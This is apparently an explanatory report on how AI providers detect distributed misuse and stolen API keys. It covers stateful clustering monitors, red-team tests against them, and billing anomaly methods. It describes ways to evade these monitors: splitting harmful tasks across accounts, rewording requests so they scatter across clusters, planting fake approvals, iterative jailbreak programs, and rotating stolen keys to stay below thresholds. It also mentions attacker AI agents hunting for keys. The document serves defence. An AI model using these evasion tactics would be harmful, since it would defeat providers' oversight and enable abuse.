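The benefit also depends on what the attacker's own model can do. The attacker in these tests used a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, to split the questions and combine the answers. A much larger open model, Qwen3 235B, answered 73% of the questions both with and without help from GPT-5. As open models improve, a provider has to worry less about questions like these and more about tasks that only its best models can do.

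The split questions were also harder to detect. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

### Remembering what one user has asked

If all the parts come from one account, the provider can judge the account's history. Showing a monitor the user's most recent requests is the simplest method, but a user who also sends many ordinary requests will push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead scored every request and kept each user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they were. When a new request arrives, a language model uses this list to assess whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system denies the user's later requests.

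With Llama 3 70B as the reader, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With Llama Guard, a much smaller, specially trained model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method seems to need a model that can connect separate requests.

Flags were much more accurate with the list, but most were still wrong. In a test where one request in 400 was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the abuse, 18.4% of flags were correct with the list, compared with 0.4% when the monitor judged each request on its own. A provider could use such flags to choose which accounts to investigate, but not to ban accounts automatically.

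A monitor may detect misuse less reliably when it reads everything than when it reads a selection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that read the complete log with one that read only 50 selected messages. When the attacks were visible only across sessions, the monitor with the complete log lost about half its recall, even though the log was well within the length the model could read. The monitor with the selection had no such drop. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets and one family of models.

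Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, records what each user has obtained, because a list of suspicious requests can miss a part of an attack that looked innocent. Experts first list the components of each attack. For phishing, these might be a page that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a model checks which components the AI's answers supplied and permanently adds them to the user's record. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a set share of the components of any one attack.

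In 336 test scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%, while Magnet had 75.0% with almost the same precision. But a simpler monitor that read the user's 20 most suspicious messages reached 72.0%. Magnet's advantage was clearest when Isak and Dressman filled the histories with 25 copies of one session. Magnet's recall was then 66%, while the simpler monitor's fell to 43% because the copies left no room for other messages. However, Magnet can find only attacks that experts have broken down into parts in advance, and the tests covered only two such attacks.

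All these methods assume that the provider knows which sessions belong to the same user. If the attacker uses a new account for each part of a task, every account's history is short and looks harmless. Payment and network data may link some of the accounts. Otherwise the provider has to look for connections between the accounts' requests.

### Matching requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that detects misuse spread over many accounts while the attack is still under way. To test it, they had one model divide a hacking task among AI agents that used separate accounts and were not given the overall goal. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks split up within one conversation but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

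The coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hard hacking exercises alone and 37–40% with help from GPT-5.2 agents. A stronger coordinator, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and did no better with disguised help. Similarly, Qwen3 235B gained nothing from GPT-5.

The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
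2. Another model computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centres of its existing clusters. A cluster is a group of similar conversations from any account, and its centre is roughly the average of their embeddings. The request joins the nearest cluster and moves its centre slightly. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores suspicious entries with their scores, removes duplicates, and ranks the rest from most to least suspicious.
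5. If the request has a high score, or enough evidence has built up in the cluster, a second monitor reads the request with the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has built up enough evidence when it has a set number of entries above a minimum score and their scores add up to more than a threshold. The researchers tuned these settings on separate data. The second monitor is shown which session each entry came from and is instructed to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. A provider could use a more capable model for this step because it runs rarely. In the tests, both monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the improvement came from having access to more of the attack.

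The clusters keep the search fast. Suppose a provider has stored 100,000 conversations in 2,000 clusters, and each embedding contains 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every stored conversation takes 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million multiplications, while comparing it with the cluster centres takes 2,000 × 1,000 = 2 million. Regrouping all the conversations would mean comparing each one with every other, which takes about 10 trillion multiplications.

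For N conversations, M clusters and d numbers in each embedding, these costs grow as dN, dM + M log M, and dN². The saving therefore depends on having far fewer clusters than conversations. Most of the saving would disappear if customers' requests were so varied that most of them started a new cluster.

In the experiments, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor. Most of the extra delay affected the few requests sent to the second monitor.

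Providers already group conversations after they take place. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes finding patterns of misuse with Clio, a tool that clusters conversations, and a method for summarising many conversations at once. Such analysis is fast enough for investigations but too slow for a monitor that has to stop the next request.

### Five requests from five accounts

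Suppose the thief from the earlier example sends one request from each of five accounts. The provider sends any request scoring at least 0.70 to the second monitor. It also uses the second monitor when a cluster has five entries that each score at least 0.30 and together total more than 1.90. (These numbers are invented.) All five requests mention the same shop and its database, so they go into the same cluster.

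| Account | Request | Score | Cluster total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the tables in the shop's database | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | Explain how the shop's server makes backups | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| C | Write a script that copies the customer table to a file | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| D | Compress the file and set a password | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| E | Upload the file to an outside address | 0.50 | 1.95 |

No single request scores close to 0.70, but the fifth raises the cluster's score past 1.90. The second monitor then reads all five requests together and can refuse the upload. By then, the first four accounts have received their answers, so the attack has run for four steps before detection.

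Five employees moving the shop's data to a new host could send the same requests, so crossing the threshold only triggers a review of the evidence by the second monitor, which may well allow the upload.

Adding up the highest scores works better than averaging all of them. If 20 harmless requests with scores of 0.05 join the cluster, the average falls from 0.39 to 0.12, but the five highest scores still total 1.95. However, a busy cluster can cross the threshold without any attacker. If one innocent request in 100 scores 0.40, a cluster of 500 innocent requests will contain about five such scores, which total 2.00.

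### What the monitor caught in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks among harmless conversations from public collections, mostly of AI agents writing code or using websites. They tested ratios of 10 and 100 harmless conversations to each attack conversation, and drew new samples of harmless conversations five times. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

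| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85.0% of campaigns.

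The stateful monitor was also faster. At 100 to one, it let through 25.4 harmful steps before detection at a setting that caught 85.0% of campaigns, while the standard monitor let through 37.2 at a setting that caught 68.3%. The step counts seem to describe the slowest detections and aren't averages, but the paper labels them TTD99 in the text and TTD90 in a caption. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so some of the improvement may come from missing fewer campaigns.

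An attacker who gets 25 steps into a hacking task may already have done a lot of damage. A false-positive rate of 4.30% is also very high for a system that refuses requests. It means interrupting about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the standard monitor. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe refused 0.05% of queries. That rate is per query and the 4.30% is per conversation, which can contain many queries, but the gap is still large.

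The test also used a stand-in for a real policy on hacking. The monitor had to refuse exploit tasks from public hacking exercises and allow ordinary programming and defensive security work. The researchers used these exercises because they needed realistic tasks with a clear label, and they don't argue that providers should refuse them. Real customers include security testers with permission to break into a system, and a provider would have to recognise them without such labels.

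Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the monitors ran at different false-positive rates in the two settings. The advantage may narrow because, as in the busy cluster in the example above, more innocent requests look slightly suspicious and end up near each other when traffic grows. A large provider probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for each one that belongs to an attack of this kind.

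### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally couldn't. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again.

The researchers found two main weaknesses. First, changes in wording could spread one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster collected enough evidence. The researchers then matched each request to a set of related clusters. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the second monitor only the most suspicious entries.

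The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't designed it for. People working on a jailbreak tried many versions of it and reused them when they switched accounts, so the second monitor could read several versions side by side. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but levelled off after a few thousand tokens.

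This makes the method useful against persistent jailbreaks, because earlier attempts still count against an attacker who has to start again with a new account. In 644 sessions, the testers tried to mislead the second monitor with fake approvals and similar text, and the system caught 528 of those sessions (82%). But six people attacking the same set of exercises probably resemble each other more than attackers on a real service do, so the clusters may have formed unusually easily.

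Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a version of the monitor against programs that automate jailbreaking. These programs send thousands of similar prompts, receive only a signal of whether each one was blocked, and keep the changes that help. Two of them succeeded on 77% and 80% of harmful requests against a classifier that judged each prompt separately, but on 0% and 9% against the stateful monitor. Once the system had blocked their clusters, every new attempt failed, so the programs had no information about which changes helped.

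Sabolić and colleagues tested a cruder version of the original design. It reviewed every cluster that reached five requests, whether or not the cluster looked suspicious. If it judged a cluster harmful, it refused every later request in that cluster, including any from innocent users asking about the same subject. In the design by Brown and colleagues, the second monitor decides separately on each request it reviews.

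Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues adapted to the monitor's general design succeeded up to 100% of the time. So a provider can't rely on clustering alone, even though it stops attackers who haven't prepared for it.

### When innocent users look coordinated

Clustering finds groups of similar requests, but innocent people also form such groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used real chat logs to study how far this limits the detection of groups of accounts that covertly collect a model's answers to train another model. The main finding was that a monitor can detect such a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users in the same week.

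In weeks held out for the final test, Khilar's system caught simple campaigns by 50 accounts 86–100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at each account separately had caught almost none. But the attackers made up 14–50% of the monitored accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector caught enough campaigns with few enough false alarms to be usable. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would make up 0.05%.

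The system also couldn't distinguish harvesting from testing. When Khilar simulated innocent groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, the groups set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as the real target did.

The method worked much better when it already had some of the attackers' accounts. Given 30% of them, it found 96–100% of the group, although Khilar also gave it the group's size and set the thresholds with knowledge of the test data. A provider that has linked a few accounts through payment or network data could therefore use their requests to look for the rest, which is easier than searching all its traffic for an unknown group.

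## How does a stolen key show up in usage and billing data?

A provider can often notice a stolen key from usage metadata alone, without the request text it needs to compare requests across accounts. A thief rarely uses a key exactly as its owner did, and the differences begin before the heavy use that appears on the bill.

### From a validity check to heavy use

People who steal keys in bulk need a quick way to find out which ones work and what each gives access to. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, takes apart a script that does this for Amazon Bedrock. Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found it on VirusTotal, a site that collects suspicious files. The script goes through a list of AWS credentials and runs the same checks on each:

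1. It asks AWS whose credential it is. The call, GetCallerIdentity, returns the account number and the user's identity. AWS answers it even if the credential has no permissions.
2. It calls ListFoundationModels in every selected region to see which models are on offer. (A region is a group of data centres that AWS runs as a separate unit.)
3. It sends a model the word "ping" and limits the answer to four tokens. Any successful reply counts as access.
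4. If the user has chosen the option, it looks up the account's promotional credits, which show how much free use is left to steal.

A script testing a stolen key tries cheaper models first, and even at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, four output tokens cost less than two hundredths of a cent. That is too little to trigger any billing alarm, but the activity log still records the calls. Heavy use comes later, perhaps by someone who bought the key.

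Failed calls are also useful evidence. Antipov (2026) reports in *Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети* that Datadog saw similar activity at 12 organisations in 30 days, mostly failed attempts to list models in several regions. In one case the listing worked, but AWS then refused the calls to Anthropic's models. Datadog has not tied the scripts to any of these incidents.

The script also recognises an error that AWS returns when an account has never filled in Anthropic's form describing its intended use of Claude. If the owner has never tried to use Claude, that error is a strong hint that somebody else has. In an earlier attack that Sysdig described, the trial call asked for an answer of minus one tokens, which is invalid. The model wrote nothing, but the attackers could tell from the type of error whether they had access. A rule that checks only successful calls would miss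 such a call.

Such rules also have to cover different ways of making the same request. The script uses Bedrock's Converse call, while two credential-harvesting platforms that Datadog studied earlier used InvokeModel. McCloskey advises defenders to watch both.

Each of these calls has innocent uses. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* guide, for example, suggests listing the available models to test whether a key works from a given address. An identity check, listings in several regions and a tiny request are more suspicious when they all come within seconds from an address that has never used the key. A provider that checks for this sequence as it happens, rather than overnight, may be able to suspend the key before heavy use starts.

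### What changes when heavy use starts

Once the thief starts using the key in earnest, several things may change at once.

| Signal | What the provider may see | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more requests or tokens per hour | A product launch |
| Hours | Steady use through the owner's night | A scheduled job |
| Location | A new country or hosting company | A move to new servers |
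| Model | A switch from a cheap model to the most capable one | An upgrade |
| Region | Calls in cloud regions the owner has never used | A search for spare capacity |
| New keys or services | Keys created minutes ago, or a model service switched on for the first time | A new project |

A high volume of calls can be the clearest sign of a stolen key. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an incident from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) in which attackers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the Google report's contrast between cryptojacking, which uses up a victim's resources gradually, and stolen model access, which can produce large charges within hours.

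In several of the incidents, the victims had never switched on the model services that the attackers used. Any use of those services was therefore abnormal, and a provider can detect it without statistics. On AWS, the misuse may start with somebody accepting the terms for a new model, which Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI workloads in AWS* lists as an attack pattern to watch for. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock console activity* describes a rule that raises an alert if a long-term access key is used for Bedrock calls that normally come only from the AWS website.

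Attackers can also keep each count low. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that they spread calls over several regions, which an alarm covering only one region will miss. One attacker in Google's report repeatedly created service accounts (identities for software rather than people) and deleted them soon afterwards, while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the attack had cost. None of these accounts lasted long enough to have a normal pattern of use, so the provider has to monitor the organisation's total usage and treat a rapid series of new accounts as a warning sign in itself.

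The location of a request is weak evidence that a key was stolen. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who worked from rented Google Cloud machines in cities including Tokyo, Singapore and Brussels, and tried stolen credentials on Bedrock within ten seconds of taking them. Much ordinary business software also runs on rented cloud machines, so its requests can come from similar addresses.

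Several weak signals together can be strong evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that thieves are using one key in 10,000 on a given day. A new region is 20 times as common on stolen keys as on others, night-time use is five times as common, and a sudden change of model is ten times as common. If the signals are independent, a key that shows all three has its odds of theft multiplied by 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000. The odds rise from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the provider also finds the trial sequence, and that is 50 times as common on stolen keys, the odds become five to one, or 83%. In practice the signals overlap, so multiplying the numbers will exaggerate the risk. For example, a company that moves its software abroad may change its region, address and hours on the same day.

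### How far from normal is too far?

To decide whether a rise in volume is abnormal, a provider needs a baseline, which is a record of the key's normal usage. Comparing each hour with the same hour on similar days works better than using a single daily average, because most businesses are busier at some hours than others.

Suppose the key of the shop with the chatbot uses an average of 200,000 tokens between 10 and 11 on weekday mornings. The standard deviation, which measures how much the figure typically varies, is 40,000. The provider can then express any hour's use as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

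z = (tokens used − average) / standard deviation

If a thief adds 60,000 tokens to an average morning hour, the total is 260,000 and z is 60,000 / 40,000 = 1.5. If the average between 3 and 4 a.m. is 10,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 5,000, the same 60,000 extra tokens give z = 12. A thief who works during the owner's busy hours is much harder to notice.

The simplest alarm goes off when z exceeds a fixed threshold, often 3. If normal use follows a bell curve, z for a key that hasn't been stolen will exceed 3 about once in 740 hours, or roughly once a month. A provider with 100,000 active keys would get about 135 false alarms an hour. The real number would probably be higher, because product launches and faulty programs produce large jumps more often than a bell curve predicts.

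A new key has no baseline, so the provider has to use one from similar customers. An older key's baseline can be misleading if it includes stolen use. If the provider calculates it from the last four weeks and a thief has used the key steadily throughout, the theft will look normal. Keeping an older baseline for comparison helps, although a growing business's legitimate use will also differ from its old figures.

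### Adding up small excesses

An alarm with a threshold of 3 judges every hour separately, so it forgets that the five hours before were also a little high. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, remembers them. Factories have long used this method to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. For each hour t, the provider calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k comes off every hour's score, so that ordinary ups and downs don't accumulate. The "max" stops S from falling below zero. Without it, a quiet month would leave S far below zero, and a thief could use a great deal before it climbed back.

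With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a thief who adds exactly 1.5 standard deviations every hour raises S by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 each time. S reaches 5 in the fifth hour and 6 in the sixth, which sets off the alarm. The result is the same in this less regular example, where the scores average 1.5:

| Hour | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
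| 6 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

No hour comes near the threshold of 3. In real traffic, the owner's use also varies, so some hours would exceed 3 by chance. With an average excess of 1.5, about 7% of hours would do so, and the simple alarm would take 15 hours on average to go off. The cumulative sum takes about six hours and gives fewer false alarms, roughly one every 930 hours for each key.

These figures assume that each hour's variation is independent of the last. In practice, busy hours tend to follow other busy hours, which makes a cumulative sum produce more false alarms. A cumulative sum can also react more slowly to a sudden jump. An hour with z = 4 crosses the simple threshold immediately but raises S from zero to only 3.5. A provider can run both alarms, since neither takes much computing power.

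### Why thieves spread their use over many keys

The hacktivist who attacked European parties rotated between stolen keys, and the arithmetic above shows why this works. Suppose a thief has 200 keys like the shop's and adds 0.3 standard deviations of usage an hour to each. That is 12,000 tokens per key, or 2.4 million across all 200. If the requests are like the sample exchange that costs 3.7 cents on Fable 5.2, the thief gets more than 900 exchanges an hour, worth about $34, or roughly $24,500 over a 30-day month.

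On any one key, each hour's excess adds 0.3 to S and the allowance subtracts 0.5, so S keeps falling back towards zero. Chance variation will still occasionally set off an alarm on one of the keys, but it will look like any other false alarm.

The pattern is much clearer if the provider adds up the z-scores of all 200 keys. The thief contributes 200 × 0.3 = 60. If the keys vary independently, their random ups and downs partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is not 200 but √200, or about 14.1. The pooled score is therefore

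(200 × 0.3) / √200 = 0.3 × √200 ≈ 4.2

This is above 3 after a single hour, although no individual key looks unusual.

But pooling helps only if the provider knows which keys belong together. If it pools 10,000 keys and the thief has 200 of them, the total still rises by 60, but the standard deviation is now √10,000 = 100. The pooled score is therefore only 0.6, which is indistinguishable from an ordinary hour. The provider can't test every possible group of 200 either, because there are far too many, and some would have high scores by chance. It needs other evidence that the keys are linked, such as a shared network address or payment card.

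Theft is also harder to detect when customers' usage rises and falls together. Businesses in the same country get busy at the same times, and a new model may raise everyone's use in the same week. If the correlation between any two of the 200 keys is only 0.05, the standard deviation of the total rises from 14.1 to about 47, and the thief's score drops from 4.2 to 1.3. Providers can reduce the problem by first subtracting the change that affects all customers.

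### Metering is faster than billing

Billing converts metered token counts into charges by applying prices, discounts and credits. A provider has the counts as soon as it serves a request, but customers often see the charges much later.

Anthropic's reports normally show token counts within minutes but costs only by the day. Anthropic now recommends a newer version of the reporting service, which can also break down costs by key. The usage report lists no key ID for prompts run in the playground, a page on Anthropic's website for trying out prompts. A thief who has taken over the owner's login could therefore generate usage that isn't linked to any key.

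General cloud platforms have been slower to report costs. In 2025, AWS typically updated the figures behind its budget alerts every 8 to 12 hours, and Microsoft's cost data for Azure typically took 8 to 24 hours to appear. An attack like the one with 500,000 calls could end before its cost appeared on either platform. AWS also publishes token counts for Bedrock through its monitoring service, usually within minutes, so Bedrock customers are better off setting alarms on tokens than on dollars.

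Billing data can also be misleading. A thief can use up an account's promotional credits while the amount due remains zero, which may be one reason the script that Datadog found looks for credits. Charges can also continue after the customer tries to stop them. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes even after deleting every key. Late metering is one possible explanation.

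### Alerts and caps

Customers sometimes mistake an alert, which only sends a message, for a hard cap, which stops the service. Providers haven't always offered both. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a user quotes earlier documentation saying that a project would keep running after it exceeded its monthly budget.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* guide now describes both kinds of control, for a whole organisation or a single project. A monthly limit is a hard cap only if the customer switches on enforcement. Once spending reaches the limit, OpenAI rejects further requests until the next month or until the customer raises or removes the limit.

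Anthropic's *Rate limits* page describes similar limits for an organisation or workspace, along with caps that Anthropic sets based on the customer's usage tier. Google also has both, and its *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* explains that Google's own cap applies to the whole billing account, separately from any caps the customer sets on projects.

| Provider | Cap the customer can set | Monthly cap the provider sets | Delay before the customer's cap works |
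|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation or project | Depends on tier | Not instant; slight overrun possible |
| Anthropic | Organisation or workspace | $500, $1,000 or $200,000; none for customers on custom terms | Not stated |
| Google (Gemini API) | Project | $250, $2,000 or from $20,000 to over $100,000 | About 10 minutes |

The Google amounts come from Google's billing guide. According to PPC Land, the customer pays for any overrun during the ten-minute delay. Those ten minutes would cost about $700 at a rate of $100,000 a day, which some victims in Google's report exceeded.

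Google Cloud has also introduced a broader cap. According to its *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google Cloud sends emails when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then pauses the chosen service for the rest of the period. The cap is based on estimated gross costs, so promotional credits shouldn't hide the theft. In the public preview, each cap was limited to one project and one service. IT Brief UK reports that the cap should take effect within minutes for AI services, but that fixed commitment fees continue afterward.

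AWS and Microsoft also let customers set budgets, but in 2025 these mainly sent alerts. AWS customers could set permissions to be removed automatically once spending passed a threshold, but this depended on the same slow cost data. Azure's ordinary budgets left everything running unless the customer built an automatic shutdown. Microsoft did enforce a spending limit on some accounts that ran on free credit.

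The caps that providers set are often too high to protect a customer from a serious loss. At Anthropic's standard limits for its lowest paid tier, a thief can send Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 input tokens a minute and receive 100,000 output tokens. That costs $4 + $4 = $8 a minute, so the thief would reach the $500 cap in just over an hour. On the highest standard tier, the limits allow $64 a minute, or $3,840 an hour, and the cap is $200,000. A thief could run at full speed for 52 hours before reaching it. (Both calculations leave out cached text, which Anthropic charges for at a lower rate but doesn't count towards the input limit.)

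Anthropic also limits how quickly use can grow. An organisation can exceed its recent peak for a model by only a fixed amount each minute, and requests beyond that fail. This slows a sudden jump in use and produces a distinctive error, which would be worth investigating on an account that has never had one. But the limit rises as use grows, so a thief who increases use gradually would hardly be affected. The limit also doesn't apply to requests submitted in batches.

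### Restricting where and how a key works

Limits on IP addresses and permissions can stop a thief before any money is spent. An OpenAI customer can list up to 50 addresses or address ranges, and OpenAI will then reject requests from anywhere else, even with a valid key. A project's own list replaces the organisation's instead of adding to it, so one poorly configured project can leave a gap. Changes take up to 15 minutes to take effect. The list doesn't restrict who can sign in to OpenAI's website, where an intruder with the owner's password could change it. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a similar control for large customers.

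A rejected request can also reveal a stolen key. If someone uses a valid key from outside the key's list of allowed addresses, either the owner's network has changed or someone has copied the key. The owner can usually tell which within a few minutes, before a thief has received any answers. This only works for customers whose software runs from predictable addresses.

Permissions can limit a credential to particular models or actions. The shop's chatbot needs to call one model but doesn't need to list others, create keys or look up credits. If its key allowed only that call, most steps in the validation script would fail and leave errors in the log. Google's report recommends restricting keys by model and setting a quota for each model, so a stolen chatbot key couldn't be used to call the most expensive ones.

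### Why a cap doesn't identify the thief

A cap applies to total spending, including a thief's. Suppose the shop normally spends $600 a month and has a cap of $1,000. By the tenth of the month it has spent $200, and then a thief spends $800 in one night. The cap limits the loss to $800, but it also takes the shop's chatbot offline for the rest of the month, because the provider rejects the owner's requests along with the thief's.

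The shop learns from the cap only that spending has reached $1,000. If the chatbot has its own key and the thief stole a different one, the usage report will show which key to replace. If the thief and the chatbot used the same key, the shop's best clues are the hours of use and the models used, since Anthropic's usage report can't be sorted by the sender's network address. The provider has those addresses, so it can separate the thief's requests from the chatbot's much more easily.

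If the shop raises the cap without replacing the key, the thief can keep using it. The thief can also continue if the shop does nothing, because the count resets on the first of the month. The user on OpenAI's forum pointed out that a thief can spend the most early in the month, when little of the cap has been used. Some thieves can also change the cap themselves. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those keys gave full control of the owners' accounts.

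A cap also doesn't stop small thefts. If a thief takes $10 a day from the shop, its monthly bill rises to about $900, which is too low to trigger the cap.

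## How soon are leaked keys abused, and who notices first?

A provider that knows a key has leaked can disable it or warn the owner before usage looks abnormal. The time available depends on how quickly thieves find the key, test it and start using it heavily. Researchers have measured these delays by leaking keys on purpose.

### Keys planted as bait

A decoy key is a working credential that someone plants so that its use reveals a thief. It has no legitimate users, so even a single call is worth investigating, and defenders don't need to learn a normal pattern of use first.

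*Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) reports a four-month experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 Docker images, which are packaged copies of software that developers share through public registries, and put AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys in each one. The researchers didn't advertise the images, but the AWS keys were used in over 140,000 calls from more than 5,000 network addresses, and thieves used up the entire balances behind the OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

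The first 100 images all went to Docker Hub. Bots took a median of 51 seconds to try the AWS keys, and the fastest attempt came after 7.86 seconds. They had tried 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Docker Hub's download counter runs five or six minutes behind, so even an owner who watched it constantly would usually be too late.

The researchers worked out how the bots probably operate:

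1. The bot asks Docker Hub for a list of images that developers have just published or updated.
2. It reads each image's manifest, which includes a history of how the developer built the image. An image consists of layers, and the history suggests which ones might contain credentials.
3. It downloads only those layers and searches them for text that looks like a key.
4. It asks AWS whose credential it has found, the same harmless call that opens the validation script Datadog discovered.

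All this takes a few seconds because the bot never runs the software. The researchers hid alarms in the images that would go off if anyone ran it. None went off in the first round, and only three did among the 200 images in the second. About half of the addresses that contacted AWS never went beyond the identity check.

Thieves watch some places for leaked keys less closely than others. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that the first attempts on leaked AWS keys came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the earliest. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a decoy AWS key, placed in an online shop's source code, that nobody tested for three days. The methods differ too much to rank the places precisely, but none of these delays is long enough for a person to reliably notice and fix the mistake.

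Some of the first calls made with a leaked key come from companies looking for leaks, not from thieves. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024), a researcher who posted decoy AWS keys on the code-sharing site GitHub says that AWS tests such keys almost immediately. He says a company that searches public code for leaked secrets followed within seconds, and that he received so many alerts he had to turn them off. An early identity check therefore shows that somebody has found the key, but the provider has to look at what the caller does next to tell whether it was a thief.

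### The wait between the test and the theft

Bots quickly tested the AWS keys in the Stony Brook experiment, but heavy use of an AI key can come much later. The OpenAI keys had small bursts of use after the researchers published each image, then none for several weeks. About a month after the last image went up, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which contained more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account.

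That is only about six requests an hour, which many small businesses would exceed. But each request averaged about 126,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. A monitor that counted tokens would have had a good chance of catching the theft, which could easily have been missed by counting requests alone.

The Claude keys didn't last as long. Thieves drained them in a single day after the researchers updated an image on day eight. The researchers speculate that thieves test keys and then sell them, and that the keys sit idle until a buyer uses them. But a provider can't count on this delay. In *AI Token Jacking*, Smith reports that Unit 42, a security research team, found that criminals put stolen AI keys into resale services within minutes.

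The delay before the loss matters more to a provider than the 7.86 seconds. If AWS had disabled each key exactly five minutes after publication, bots would already have tested 93% of them. But a provider that disabled the OpenAI key two weeks after publication would still have prevented the entire loss. The short test bursts could have served as a warning, but on a real customer's key they would look like a minor disturbance that went away by itself. An analyst might reasonably close the case just as the key went up for sale.

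In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Nobody used these keys to make calls that consumed tokens, which suggests that the bots check what a key allows and ignore keys that aren't useful. Restricting a key may therefore deter thieves as well as limit the damage.

### Decoy servers

Thieves also look for AI servers that anyone can use without a password. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe decoys of this kind run by Pillar Security. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Public scanning services list servers reachable from the internet, and one group of resellers typically tested a server two to eight hours after such scanning. The group also tried placeholder keys such as "sk-test", in case a developer had forgotten to replace one.

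The number of sessions is a poor guide to the number of attackers. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computers. In 84 days the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. A typical address sent two or three, but one sent 63,690, or 22% of the total. Most of the traffic was automated searches for servers and lists of their models. Many prompts just asked the model to repeat a phrase or do a simple sum, which is enough to find out whether a real model is answering.

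These decoys measure interest in unprotected servers rather than leaked keys. But a gateway often stores keys for several providers, so one badly protected gateway can expose them all.

Amazon saw thieves looking for exposed AI gateways. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), some of Amazon's decoys posed as model APIs from October 3 to November 5, 2026. The thieves' AI agents, called ARTEX, needed a model to run on and treated the decoys as real models, so they sent Amazon their instructions, a history of their actions, and their findings.

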